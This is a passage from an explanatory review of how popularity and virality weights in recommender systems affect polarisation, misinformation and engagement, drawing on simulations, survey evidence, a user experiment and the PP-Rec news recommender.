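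Dasaratha and He also prove that misleading states appear at the same threshold when users know how the feed works and share whatever they rationally believe to be true. So this kind of lock-in doesn't require gullible users, or opinions that drift towards what the feed shows. The 0.76 is a probability, so it isn't comparable with ω, which is a weight in a score.

*Stay or Stray* (2026) derives a critical value for groups of users instead of items. Once one group is well enough represented, the recommender's bias in its favour reinforces itself, and the system can't leave that biased state.

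### How long the recommender remembers

Davidson and Ye varied the memory window δ along with ω. With δ = 1, one item comes to dominate, because the recommender keeps recommending whatever led in the only step in its memory. This can't be true at ω = 0, where the virality share doesn't count, but they don't say how small ω can be for this to happen. With longer windows, dominance drops sharply, and the longer the window, the higher ω has to be for an item to go viral.

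Measuring virality over a longer window slows a takeover. Suppose that 11 items have shared the likes equally for 800 steps, and then one of them gets every like for 50 steps. Its virality share is 100% over the last 5 steps but only 14% over all 850, so with the longer window the recommendations barely change.

In the simplified calculation, δ has no effect on the threshold, because constant shares are the same over any window. The window does affect whether the system locks in and how long that takes, so some of the runs with a long memory might have locked in if they had continued past 1,000 steps. Davidson and Ye also measured dominance as an item's share of all the likes in a run, so a late takeover adds little to the measure.

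They raised δ in steps of 10, so the results don't show where between 1 and about 11 the sharp drop occurs. The window of 5 in their other experiments falls within that range.

### How strongly the recommender favours the top item

In the experiment on α, Davidson and Ye used 21 stances, kept ω at 0.5 and raised α from 2 to 20. Engagement rose with α throughout. In the neutral population, polarisation rose too, except for a dip at α = 14, where in some runs a single item took over.

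One of the runs at α = 14 appears in both the full paper and the conference abstract. Users got a broad mix of items until about step 800, when the recommender began showing everyone the item with a stance of 0.1. Davidson and Ye report that this item finished with over 100,000 more likes than any other, and that opinions gathered between 0 and 0.2. If the run had stopped at step 700, the feed would have looked varied. In other runs at this setting, the recommender never settled on a single item, and results varied widely.

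The simplified calculation correctly predicts the start of this pattern. With 21 items, lock-in requires αω of at least 5.54, or α of about 11 when ω is 0.5. The calculation also implies that lock-in should become easier as α rises further, but in the simulations it becomes harder. At α = 18, Davidson and Ye's example run has no viral item, and users keep getting items from their own side of the scale.

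This happens because α multiplies the whole score, including the personal part that the simplification leaves out. With ω = 0.5 and equal virality shares, an item whose personal score is 0.3 higher than another's is 8 times as likely to appear at α = 14, and 15 times as likely at α = 18. Each user gets stuck on their own favourites before a common favourite can emerge. Beyond α = 16, the neutral population's radicalisation increased by 69% and its polarisation by 34%, but it still ended up less extreme than the two-peaked population had been at the start.

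*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) finds a critical softmax value in another model of changing preferences. Below it, users' initial preferences don't affect their long-run preferences. Above it, initial preferences help determine which item the recommender pushes, and users then drift towards that item.

The rise in polarisation depends on how impressionable the users are. With λ = 0.2 there was again a dip at α = 14, but both opinion measures fell in both populations at every value of α. A more exploitative recommender therefore polarises a neutral population only if users change their minds very quickly.

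### How many stances there are

Davidson and Ye also varied the number of stances, with α = 7 and ω = 0.5. The table compares their results with the simplified calculation.

| Stances | Lowest αω for lock-in | Lowest ω at α = 7 | What happened in the simulations at ω = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.29 | Two camps, each with its own item |
| 3 | 2.75 | 0.39 | The neutral item took over |
| 4 | 3.22 | 0.46 | An item near the centre could take over |
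| 5 | 3.56 | 0.51 | The neutral item took over |
| 9 | 4.41 | 0.63 | The neutral item took over |
| 11 | 4.69 | 0.67 | The neutral item led but usually didn't take over |
| 21 | 5.54 | 0.79 | Usually no takeover |

The calculation correctly predicts that lock-in becomes harder as the number of items grows, but it is too strict for five to nine items, probably for the reasons already given.

Virality-based filtering fails completely when there are only two items, at −1 and 1, because the personal scores then decide which item each user is shown. A user at 0.6 has a long-run personal score of 0.997 for the item at 1 and 0.059 for the item at −1. At ω = 0.5, the item at −1 would need a lead of 94 percentage points in virality share to match the other item's combined score. Users on each side therefore keep seeing the item on their side, which moves them to that end of the scale. Likes and watch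 rates both exceeded 90%, the best engagement in the experiment, but polarisation and radicalisation rose steeply.

Adding one neutral item reverses the result. With three stances, most users are closer to 0 than to either end, so the neutral item takes over and opinions gather around it. With an even number of stances, there is no neutral item, but a mild one can still take over, and opinions then gather slightly to one side of 0.

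With 11 stances, most users can find an item close to their own view. In one example run, the neutral item was still the most popular but received only 21% of all likes. This setting is the same as ω = 0.5 in the main experiment, which is at the edge of the change. Adding more stances made little further difference.

Davidson and Ye liken two stances to American two-party politics and three or more to a multiparty system, and suggest that a multiparty system would be much less polarised. The analogy is weak because the model's result depends on having an item near the middle that most people will accept, and a country can have five parties without a widely acceptable one near the centre. The experiment also changes several things at once, because each extra stance narrows the gaps between items and lowers the average virality share.

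### Does virality reduce polarisation?

Davidson and Ye conclude that viral content consistently lowered polarisation and radicalisation because the viral item always had a neutral or nearly neutral stance. This accurately summarises their simulations, but it's much less clear what we can learn from them about virality, because most of the result follows from how they set up the model.

If everyone sees the same item and every item moves people towards its stance, opinions will converge whatever the item is. When the neutral item is always shown, polarisation falls by 82% at λ = 0.9 but by only 11% at λ = 0.2. This reduction depends almost entirely on λ, which nobody has estimated for users of a video feed.

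Suppose instead that the item at 1 went viral. Under the same update rule with λ = 0.9, a user who started at 0 would end up at about 0.90, and one who started at −0.6 would end up at about 0.84. Polarisation, measured as distance from the mean, would fall by about 90%, even more than with the neutral item. Radicalisation in the neutral population would rise to more than five times its starting value. A fall in polarisation can therefore mean either that a population has become moderate or that everyone has become extreme in the same direction. Davidson and Ye didn't see an extreme item go viral, but they expect that one would radicalise the users.

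Davidson and Ye didn't see a population lock in on an item well away from the centre because their set-up makes that very unlikely. Both populations have an average opinion of about 0, and the scale is symmetrical, so the neutral item has the broadest appeal from the first step. A population with an average of 0.6 would probably lock in on something well away from the centre. They didn't test such a population, though plenty of real communities have lopsided opinions about vaccines and other subjects.

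The viral item's low watch rate is also an artefact, because the watch formula fixes it at 50% in advance. Davidson and Ye interpret the combination of many likes and a 50% watch rate as users liking the item without watching it for long, but the rate is not evidence of how people behave.

A single pool of likes also rules out the outcome people worry about most, in which each side has its own viral content. Except with two stances, Davidson and Ye never saw two items go viral in different camps, which they attribute to the virality share counting everyone's likes together. Collaborative filtering, which they plan to add, could let different items spread in different groups. Virality within groups might well increase polarisation, but their current model can't show this.

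The assumption that every item attracts people may also be wrong. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) replaced the equations for users with language models that read and write posts about topics such as remote work. When a simulated user read a post from the opposing side, it moved further towards its own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the language model. Tone also affected how far readers moved. A politely worded post with a stance of 0.6 moved readers on the other side by 0.23 on average, but adding a dismissive sentence without changing the stance cut this to 0.06.

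If people react like this, an extreme viral item could divide a population instead of uniting it around the extreme. But Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues acknowledge that how closely language models resemble human users is an open question. They also found that recommendations increased polarisation. Their recommenders had no popularity term, so this doesn't contradict Davidson and Ye's result.

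The items in Davidson and Ye's model never change either, whereas creators on real platforms adapt to what works. In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) let creators move towards the audiences the recommender gives them, and found that maximising user satisfaction made the creators cluster. Their recommender has no virality share. Adding one might draw creators towards the viral stance, which would strengthen lock-in.

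The model has not been tested on real data, so the simulations show that a shared popularity signal can make a population converge, but not how often this happens or where the population ends up.

### What goes viral on real platforms

Davidson and Ye answer the worry about extreme items by pointing out that a lot of real viral content is inoffensive memes, jokes and sounds, so a neutral viral item is realistic.

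A neutral item in the model has stance 0, which means it takes a middle position on vaccines and pulls supporters and opponents towards it. A lot of viral content, such as a funny cat video, has no position on vaccines, and people who watch it will probably keep the views they had. It may still reduce polarisation by taking up time they would have spent on partisan videos, but that effect is weaker and the model doesn't include it.

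On contested subjects, the evidence mostly suggests that emotional and hostile content is shared more. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) combined 27 studies from five laboratories, covering about 4.8 million observations. Each additional moral-emotional word made a message 12% more likely to be shared (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). At that rate, three such words go with about 40% more sharing. The original study had estimated 20% per word, so the effect was smaller in replication but still present.

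*Misinformation thrives on outrage, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a paper in *Science* that examined millions of social media interactions. Sources of misinformation consistently provoked more outrage than credible news did, and outrage made people more likely to share. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* describes a test on the social network Bluesky around the 2024 US election, in which a feed that ranked posts by engagement amplified moral, emotional and toxic content.

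Some evidence points the other way. Walton College's *Why Do Some Social Media Posts Go Viral While Others Don’t?* summarises research in which emotionally engaging content increased sharing, but politically charged content could reduce it. The studies of emotional language also don't measure stance, and moderates and extremists alike can write calmly or in outrage. These studies show that neutral wording is at a disadvantage, which makes it doubtful that neutral positions usually win, but they don't establish that extreme positions do.

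Real virality is also much briefer than lock-in. In *Evaluating the effect of viral news on social media engagement*, Sangiorgio, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) studied over 43 million Facebook posts and 770,000 YouTube videos from European news outlets. They counted a post as viral if both its reach and its interactions were far above normal. About one Facebook post in 4,600 and one video in 210 met this definition. Most viral posts brought the outlet no significant increase in engagement afterwards, and the effects that appeared fastest also faded fastest.

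In Davidson and Ye's model, users never tire of an item, even after hundreds of viewings. But each item represents a position, so it should be compared to a position that stays popular while individual posts come and go. Sangiorgio and colleagues followed outlets, not positions, so their results don't rule out a position staying popular that long. They do make it implausible that a single video could dominate a feed for hundreds of steps.

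Their review of earlier research also lists sex and violence, hateful posts, and attacks on political opponents as content that spreads unusually well. Much of that research counts reposts, while the virality share in Davidson and Ye's model counts likes. These measures can favour different items, since Rathje and Van Bavel (2025) conclude in *The Psychology of Virality* that widely shared content is often not widely liked. Who reacts also matters. In Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio's *Ranking for engagement*, polarising items rise because people with extreme views engage more than moderates do.

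## Which reactions count as popularity, and who supplies them

In Davidson and Ye's model, people with extreme opinions like a matching item no more often than moderates do, and everyone's likes count equally. On real platforms, some people react much more than others, and designers must decide how much a like or share should count compared with a click. Germano and colleagues built a model of a news ranking around these two issues, and two of those researchers later helped test a version of it on people.

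### What a click and a like are worth

In the model, people look for information about a question with a true answer, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each person starts with a rough estimate of the answer, and each news item contains one too. Both kinds of estimate follow a bell curve around the truth. People arrive one at a time, see a ranked list of items, click on one and read it. They may then like or share it, which Germano and colleagues call a "highlight".

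The platform ranks items by popularity and updates an item's popularity after each visitor:

- no click: no change
- a click without a like or share: +1
- a click followed by a like or share: +(1 + η)

The parameter η is the engagement reward. When η is 0, only clicks count. When η is 100, a click followed by a like counts as much as 101 clicks without one.

Before clicking, people can see only which side an item is on, such as for or against the vaccine. Most prefer items from their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top of the list. After reading an item, people react only if it is within half a standard deviation of their own view.

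Some people never react, and the model's main results depend on who they are. In the simplest version of the formula, the chance that a person is someone who reacts is

1 − exp(−z²/2)

where z is how many standard deviations the person's view is from the dividing line. The chance is 0 for someone exactly on the line, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two.

Germano and colleagues chose this shape to match research on Facebook. In data on over 10 million US users, people with strong political leanings shared a disproportionate amount of political news. Sport, entertainment and travel news showed no such pattern, so the cause probably isn't just that Facebook has many users with extreme views. Another study they cite found that extreme articles were about four times as likely as others to get at least 100 shares.

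### Why rewarding likes favours the extremes

When η is 0, an item's popularity doesn't depend on how extreme it is, because people can't see that before they click. Most items are close to the truth, so those items get most of the clicks.

When η is positive, an item's expected popularity is roughly proportional to

1 + η·h(y)

where h(y) is the number of likes and shares that an item with stance y can expect per click. People in the middle rarely react, so h is low there. It is also low at the far ends, where almost everyone reacts but there is almost nobody. With the simplest formula, the number of people ready to react peaks about 1.2 standard deviations from the dividing line, on both sides. Items near these two peaks therefore rise in the ranking as η increases.

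Other people then click on these items more often because they are near the top of the list, including people with moderate views, whose tastes haven't changed. Engagement also rises, but only through likes and shares, because people with strong views more often come across something they want to share. The total number of clicks stays the same, since everyone clicks on exactly one item whatever the ranking.

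Germano and colleagues measure misinformation as the average distance between the truth and the items people click on. They measure polarisation by comparing the items clicked by people on each side of the dividing line. Neither measures opinions. In their simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8. They also prove that engagement, misinformation and polarisation all rise with η if an item's average rank falls linearly as its expected popularity rises, an approximation their simulations support.

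The results reverse if everyone is equally likely to react. Most people are near the truth, so most likes go to items near the truth, and a higher η moves them up. In this version, the same increase in η reduced misinformation from 2.4 to 1.7 and polarisation from 1.8 to 1.3, while engagement still rose. Germano and colleagues think this case fits restaurant reviews, film recommendations and the practical health information that people shared early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

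The misinformation result also depends on the truth being halfway between the two sides. Extreme items are then inaccurate by definition, so "misinformation" is another measure of extremeness. In an appendix, Germano and colleagues consider a case where the truth is far from the dividing line. Many of the people who react most are then close to the truth, and rewarding their likes reduces misinformation. The model therefore explains why likes favour whatever the most active people believe, but it gives no general reason to expect likes to favour falsehood.

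### Separate rankings for each side

The ranking so far is the same for everyone. In an extension of the model, the platform works out which side each person is on and keeps a separate ranking for each side. Clicks and likes from a person's own side count in full, and those from the other side are multiplied by 1 − λ, where λ is the personalisation degree. At λ = 0 both sides see the same ranking, and at λ = 1 each side's ranking ignores the other side. If η is 10 and λ is 0.5, a click and a like together add 11 to the item's popularity on the reader's own side and 5.5 on the other.

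This λ is unrelated to the λ in Davidson and Ye's model, which is a user's susceptibility to influence. Germano and colleagues defined their λ the other way round in the June 2025 working paper, with 0 for full personalisation and 1 for a shared ranking.

Raising λ increases engagement and polarisation whether or not people with extreme views react more. It hardly affects misinformation, because the population as a whole still clicks on much the same items. Left-leaning people click on fewer right-wing items, but right-leaning people click on more.

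A platform that cared only about reducing misinformation and polarisation would set λ to 0 in both versions of the model. It would set η to 0 if people with extreme views reacted most, and as high as possible if everyone reacted equally.

### A tax on likes and shares

A platform that wants engagement will choose a high η, even though this spreads misinformation and polarisation to people who didn't react to anything. Economists call such a side effect an externality, and a standard remedy is to tax the activity that causes it. Germano and colleagues propose an "engagement tax", in which the platform pays τ for every like or share. They argue that the platform would then choose a lower η. A regulator could count likes and shares easily, and wouldn't have to decide which posts are false or tell the platform how to rank them.

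In their model, however, the tax works as a switch. Each of the N users clicks on exactly one item, so total engagement is N plus the number of likes and shares, H(η). After tax, the platform's payoff is

N + H(η) − τ·H(η) = N + (1 − τ)·H(η)

H rises with η. Each reaction is worth 1 to the platform, so the platform still wants η to be as high as possible if the tax τ is below 1, and wants η to be 0 if τ is above 1. Germano and colleagues say that the platform's preferred η falls as the tax rises, but a gradual fall would need an extra assumption, such as that each additional like is worth less to the platform than the one before.

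A tax on all likes would also do harm where everyone reacts equally, since a high η is useful there. Germano and colleagues therefore suggest that the tax could apply only to subjects such as politics and health, though someone would then have to classify posts by subject. They also recognise that a platform might respond by increasing personalisation, which would raise polarisation again.

### Survey evidence from Italy and the United States

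In January 2018, Facebook began giving more weight to shares, comments and reactions in its News Feed. Germano and colleagues treat this as an increase in η, and they used surveys to test whether Facebook users' politics became more extreme afterwards. Their difference-in-differences method compares the change among people exposed to the update with the change among people who were less exposed. The difference between these changes is the effect of the update if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

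The Italian data come from the polling company Ipsos and cover June 2017 to June 2018. Germano and colleagues compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who didn't. The US data come from six Pew Research Center surveys between January 2016 and July 2019, and the comparison is between Facebook users and users of other social media. The table gives the estimates with the most control variables. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

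| Country and outcome | Average before the update | Estimated effect | 95% range | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: political position outside the centre, centre-left and centre-right | 36% | +4.6 points | 1.3 to 7.9 | 0.10 |
| Italy: affective polarisation | 1.21 | +0.067 | 0.01 to 0.13 | 0.12 |
| US: "very liberal" or "very conservative" | 19% | +7.2 points | 0.6 to 13.9 | 0.19 |

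Affective polarisation usually means warmth towards one's own party and hostility towards others. Germano and colleagues measure it by how much a person's stated chance of voting for a party varies between parties, which doesn't measure hostility directly. They describe the effect on it as around 0.9 of a standard deviation. This must be a mistake, because their table gives an effect of 0.067 and a standard deviation of 0.57, so the effect is about 0.12 of a standard deviation.

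The effects are small to moderate, and the Italian comparison has some serious weaknesses. Ipsos didn't ask about Facebook use, so the comparison relies on internet use instead. About 60% of Italians used Facebook at the time, so many people in the comparison group must have seen the new feed too, which would tend to make the estimate too low.

Italy also held a general election in March 2018. The difference in political positions was statistically significant from the third month after the update, which could reflect a slow effect of the feed or an effect of the election. When Germano and colleagues left out January to March, the estimates stayed similar or grew slightly. That removes the campaign, but an election can have a much longer effect on people who follow politics online.

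The US surveys asked about Facebook, but only three took place before the update, at irregular intervals, so it's hard to check whether Facebook users and other social media users had been changing in the same way. Before the update, Facebook users were about 5 percentage points less likely than the other users to hold very liberal or very conservative views, and afterwards they were about 2 points more likely. When Germano and colleagues used only the 2017 and 2018 surveys, the estimated change was similar, at 7.8 points, but no longer significant even at the 10% level.

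Even if the update caused these changes, the surveys can't show that η was responsible, because Facebook made rankings more personal at the same time. The surveys also measure beliefs rather than the clicks the model predicts. A randomised experiment that removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds found no detectable change in political attitudes. Germano and colleagues suggest that the experiment's three months may have been too short, and that changing a few users' feeds can't reproduce the effects of changing everyone's.

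### Measuring how people react

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) directly tested the loop between rankings and clicks in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. They replaced the continuous scale with five political stances: extreme left, moderate left, centre, moderate right and extreme right.

They first recruited 432 US residents to measure how people use a ranked list. Each participant did four tasks, on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. In each task, participants gave their own stance on the topic and clicked on one of ten news articles about a single event. The list had two articles for each stance, in a random order for each participant. After seeing the article they chose, participants reported whether they would like it, share it, do both or do nothing if they came across it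 on social media.

Participants showed a mild position bias. An article was 1.09 times as likely to get a click as an equally appealing one just below it. This effect compounds down the list, so if all ten articles were equally appealing, the top one would get 14% of clicks and the bottom one 7%. A bias this weak can't produce the near-total takeover in Davidson and Ye's simulations, where the recommender chooses the only item a user sees.

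People also preferred articles that shared their stance. Participants in the centre chose centrist articles about twice as often as chance would predict, and those at the extremes chose matching articles about 1.5 times as often.

Among participants who clicked on an article, about 50% of those on the extreme left and 47% of those on the extreme right said they would like or share it, compared with 30% to 40% of moderates and people in the centre. This supports the assumption that people with extreme views react more, but the difference is much smaller than in the formula used by Germano and colleagues, where people in the very middle never react. The rates are probably much higher than on a real feed, because participants had to answer a question about liking and sharing, and their answers had no consequences.

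People who are moderate overall may also contribute to the U shape, since many participants who described themselves that way took an extreme position on a particular topic. On gender policies, right-leaning participants reacted less than the U shape would predict.

### Twenty-four evolving rankings

In the second experiment, 1,534 participants used rankings that changed as people clicked. D'Ignazi and colleagues compared two settings. In one, only clicks counted and everyone saw the same ranking (η = 0, λ = 0). In the other, a like or share added 100, and people on the left, in the centre and on the right each saw a ranking based only on their own group's reactions (η = 100, λ = 1). They ran 24 independent rankings, three for each setting and topic, each with about 250 visitors. Participants didn't know how the platform had ordered the list.

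The table shows the average rank of each kind of article, where 1 is the top of the list and 10 is the bottom. Each stance has two articles, so the best possible average is 1.5.

| Setting and audience | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks only, shared ranking | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Likes rewarded, left-leaning users | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
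| Likes rewarded, centre users | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Likes rewarded, right-leaning users | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

In the shared, click-only ranking, centrist articles were clearly the most popular. In the other setting, extreme-right articles rose to the top for right-leaning users. The change was milder for left-leaning users, for whom moderate-left articles came first and centrist articles still ranked slightly above extreme-left ones. Users in the centre still saw centrist articles at the top.

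Clicks changed in the same direction. Compared with the click-only setting, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side and about 15% to 20% less often on centrist ones. Participants in the centre showed no significant change.

D'Ignazi and colleagues also calculated what they call audience extremism (the average distance of the clicked articles from the centre) and audience polarisation (the gap between the average stances of the articles that right- and left-leaning users clicked on). Extremism rose on all four topics, though not significantly on climate change. Polarisation rose on every topic except gender policies.

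These significance tests treat individual clicks as independent, but everyone who uses the same ranking is influenced by the same earlier visitors. D'Ignazi and colleagues found the same pattern when they grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50. This helps, but blocks from the same ranking still share a history. A test that treats each ranking as one observation has only three observations per setting for each topic, so even perfect separation between the settings gives a one-sided p-value of 0.05. The consistency across topics is therefore more convincing than the p-values.

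### Which change mattered more

The experiment changed η and λ together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from rewarding likes and how much from separating the audiences. Measuring each effect separately would take two more groups of rankings, one with only the reward for likes and one with only the personalisation. D'Ignazi and colleagues acknowledge this, and they combined the two because platforms usually do.

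The researchers varied η and λ separately in simulations based on the behaviour they had measured in the first experiment. They ran each setting 1,000 times with 250 simulated users. Extremism and polarisation rose with both parameters, but personalisation had the stronger effect. Personalisation alone produced more polarisation than the reward for likes alone. It also produced more extremism on immigration and climate change, and about as much on gender policies and vaccination.

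The simulations predicted the results of the human experiment fairly well. Simulated and observed results had a correlation of 0.88 for both extremism and polarisation, across eight combinations of topic and setting, and 0.97 for the distribution of clicks. This makes the simulations more credible for settings that weren't tested on people. But the human experiment used only two settings, both at corners of the parameter range, so it didn't test either parameter alone.

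The average ranks also suggest that personalisation mattered a lot. The participants leaned slightly left, and right-wing articles were near the bottom of the shared ranking. A separate ranking for right-leaning users removes everyone else's clicks, which would raise right-wing articles even if likes had no effect on the ranking.

### Agreement with the neutral viral item

The click-only result is similar to Davidson and Ye's simulations, where the item that took over was always neutral or nearly so. In both, popularity came from a single pool, and people with strong views had no extra influence on it. The centre won even though many participants placed themselves towards the extremes, just as the neutral item won in Davidson and Ye's two-peaked population.

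The reasons partly differ, though. In Davidson and Ye's model, the neutral item changes people's opinions, and they then like it more. In the experiment, each participant clicked only once per topic, so the ranking could not change their minds before a second click. Centrist articles rose only because different people kept choosing them.

The design may also have helped the centrist articles. The list labelled each article only as left, centre or right, so someone choosing by label had four left-wing articles, four right-wing ones and two centrist ones to pick from. If each label had received a third of the clicks, each centrist article would have received twice as many as any other. Some participants may also have chosen the centre label because they thought it meant reliable reporting rather than a position halfway between the two sides.

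### The same popularity weight with different likers

An example with invented numbers shows how popularity depends on who reacts. A feed has 100 users, of whom 30 are committed to the left, 40 are in the middle and 30 are committed to the right. Each group has one item, which all its members click. An item's popularity is its clicks plus η times its likes, and its share is its popularity divided by the total for all three items.

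The table gives the centre item's share, then the share of each of the other two. The last column counts likes but not clicks, as Davidson and Ye's virality share does.

| Users who like the item they clicked | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 5 | Likes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of every group | 40%, 30% | 40%, 30% | 40%, 30% | 40%, 30% |
| 60% of committed users, 20% of the middle | 40%, 30% | 33%, 33% | 25%, 37.5% | 18%, 41% |
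| 48% of committed users, 35% of the middle | 40%, 30% | 38%, 31% | 35%, 32.5% | 33%, 34% |

If everyone likes items at the same rate, η makes no difference and the centre item leads. In the second row, the committed users are three times as likely to like what they click, and the centre item loses its lead once η is above 1.

Suppose the recommender adds this share to a personal score with a virality weight ω of 0.5. For a user who leans slightly left, the personal scores are 0.80 for the centre item and 0.72 for the left one. With equal like rates, the centre item scores 0.60 and the left item 0.51. With the unequal rates in the second row and η = 5, the centre item scores 0.525 and the left item 0.548. The left item now comes first only because other people's likes have changed. The two items tie at a virality weight of 0.39, or 0.26 if only likes count.

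The third row uses like rates close to those D'Ignazi and colleagues measured. These rates are just unequal enough to cancel the centre's advantage in numbers. Even when only likes count, the left item leads the centre item by less than one percentage point, and the break-even weight for the same user is about 0.90. A shared pool of likes would therefore barely favour the extremes with these group sizes. Larger committed groups or a wider gap in like rates would strengthen the effect, and the Facebook data on heavily shared articles suggest the gap may be wider on real platforms.

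## Learning the weight from data

Davidson and Ye chose ω by hand and gave every user the same value. A service with millions of logged clicks can fit the weight to those clicks instead, and can fit a different one for each user. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *PP-Rec*, built a news recommender that does this. Its score is

score = (1 − g) × personal match + g × popularity

The gate g is a number between 0 and 1. Qi and colleagues call it η, but it is unrelated to the engagement reward. The system computes the personal match by turning the articles a reader has clicked into one list of numbers and the candidate article into another, then combining the two lists as in matrix factorisation. A small neural network computes g from the reader's list.

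Training sets all of these parts at once. The system takes an article the reader clicked and one they ignored in the same list, and adjusts its parameters to increase the clicked article's lead in score. That lead is

(1 − g) × (lead in match) + g × (lead in popularity)

Raising g slightly therefore helps whenever the clicked article's lead over the other article in the pair is larger on popularity than on match. Over many pairs, g rises for readers who tend to click popular articles and falls for those who tend to click articles that match their own history.

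Like the value of ω, the value of g means little in isolation, because the popularity score has its own trainable weights. The system can therefore increase the influence of popularity for every reader without changing g. Only differences in g between readers are easy to interpret.

### Estimating popularity

PP-Rec measures popularity mainly by click rate, the number of clicks an article received in the last hour divided by the number of times the service showed it. Suppose the service showed one article 10,000 times and got 300 clicks, and showed another 500 times and got 50. The first has six times as many clicks, but its click rate is 3%, compared with 10% for the second. Ranking by number of clicks would keep promoting the first article largely because the service had already promoted it.

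Click rate is unreliable for an article that few people have seen, since just two clicks from ten showings give a rate of 20%. PP-Rec therefore adds an estimate of popularity that needs no clicks. One network predicts popularity from the article's text, since some topics, such as an earthquake, will probably interest many people. Another predicts it from the article's age in hours. A second gate mixes the two predictions, with a weight that depends on the article, because some stories go out of date faster than others.

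Click rate corrects for how often the service showed an article, but not for where in the list it appeared or who saw it. An article near the top gets more clicks per showing, and so does one that a personalised system shows only to likely readers. Qi and colleagues' claim that click rate eliminates the bias from unequal exposure is therefore too strong.

Click rate ranks articles much better than click counts do. In *Algorithms and System Architecture for Immediate Personalized News Recommendations*, Yoneda, Koide and colleagues (2019) grouped users of the Japanese news app NewsPass by reading history and ranked articles by their popularity within similar groups. When every available article was a candidate, click rate scored 0.139 on a standard measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.100 for click counts.

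### How well PP-Rec predicts clicks

No public dataset contained news popularity, so Qi and colleagues built two from Microsoft's logs. One, MSN, covers four weeks of the Microsoft News website in late 2019, with about 490,000 users and 161,000 articles. The other, Feeds, covers three months of a commercial news feed in early 2020, with about 99,000 users and 4.1 million articles. In both, they trained on earlier logs and tested on 500,000 later lists.

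The table reports AUC and nDCG@10. AUC is the percentage of pairs of one clicked and one unclicked article in which the method ranks the clicked article higher, so guessing gives 50. nDCG@10 is a score from 0 to 100 for the first ten places, with more credit for clicked articles nearer the top.

| Method | MSN: AUC | MSN: nDCG@10 | Feeds: AUC | Feeds: nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of views | 54.1 | 31.6 | 59.0 | 32.4 |
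| Number of recent views | 55.7 | 36.6 | 56.3 | 33.9 |
| Click rate | 65.7 | 38.7 | 66.4 | 40.7 |
| Best of seven personal-only methods | 66.7 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 42.1 |
| PP-Rec | 71.1 | 50.5 | 72.1 | 43.5 |

Ranking by click rate alone, in the same order for every user, comes within two AUC points of the best personal method on both datasets. Combining the two adds about four points. The gain in nDCG@10 is ten points on MSN but only 1.4 on Feeds, a difference that Qi and colleagues don't explain.

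PP-Rec also processes articles and reading histories differently from the personal-only methods, so popularity may not account for its whole gain over them. Removing either the popularity score or the match made PP-Rec less accurate, so both contribute. Qi and colleagues didn't test a version with one g for all readers, so their results are stronger evidence for mixing in popularity than for giving each reader a separate weight.

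PP-Rec's recommended articles also differed more from each other than those of the personal-only methods, and readers clicked on more topics that were new to them, at every list length from one to ten articles. In one example, a reader who had clicked three football stories also clicked a popular crime story, which PP-Rec had ranked first and the best personal-only method on MSN had left out of its top three. Both measures were calculated for one reader at a time, so they don't show whether different readers' lists became more alike, which popular stories can cause even while widening each reader's list.

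### New readers and regular readers

A simple statistical model shows how g should depend on the length of a reader's history. Suppose that match and popularity are both unbiased estimates of how much a reader will like an article, with independent errors. The error variance of the match shrinks in proportion to the number of clicks n, while that of popularity stays the same. The mix with the smallest expected squared error then has

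g = k / (k + n)

where k is the number of clicks at which the two estimates are equally reliable. Take k = 20, and two invented articles. A crime story has a popularity of 0.8 and a match of 0.2 for this reader, while a football story has a popularity of 0.3 and a match of 0.9.

| Clicks in history | g | Score of crime story | Score of football story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
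| 5 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

The crime story leads until the reader has made about 14 clicks. PP-Rec doesn't use this formula. Its gate takes as input only the numbers that summarise what the person has read, not a direct count of clicks. Qi and colleagues don't report the values of g it learned, but they found that PP-Rec beat four personalised methods among readers with zero, one, three or five past clicks.

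A user with a long history doesn't always need a low g, because some people like popular items. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) compares the popularity of what a user has chosen with the popularity of what the system recommends. It then adjusts the recommender for each user, towards popular or niche items, so that the two match.

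When personal data are weak, popularity is a good fallback in some settings but not in others. *Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that, for users with little history, a list of popular films put a relevant film in the top ten 26.8% of the time, against 0.8% for a method based on a language model. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Observation User Reactivation with Gap-Driven Dimensional Gating*, found that popularity did worse than personal history for Amazon video-game customers who returned after more than a year. A list of recently popular games included the customer's next item about 0.1% of the time, hardly better than chance, compared with 3.1% for a standard model that used only the customer's old history.

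Ding and colleagues raised this to 4.7% with a gate that depends on both the history and the length of the absence. The gate mixes the customer's old profile with one fitted to all users, using a separate weight for each of the profile's 128 numbers. It can therefore keep some of the customer's old interests and replace others, which a single g can't do.

### Counting popularity twice

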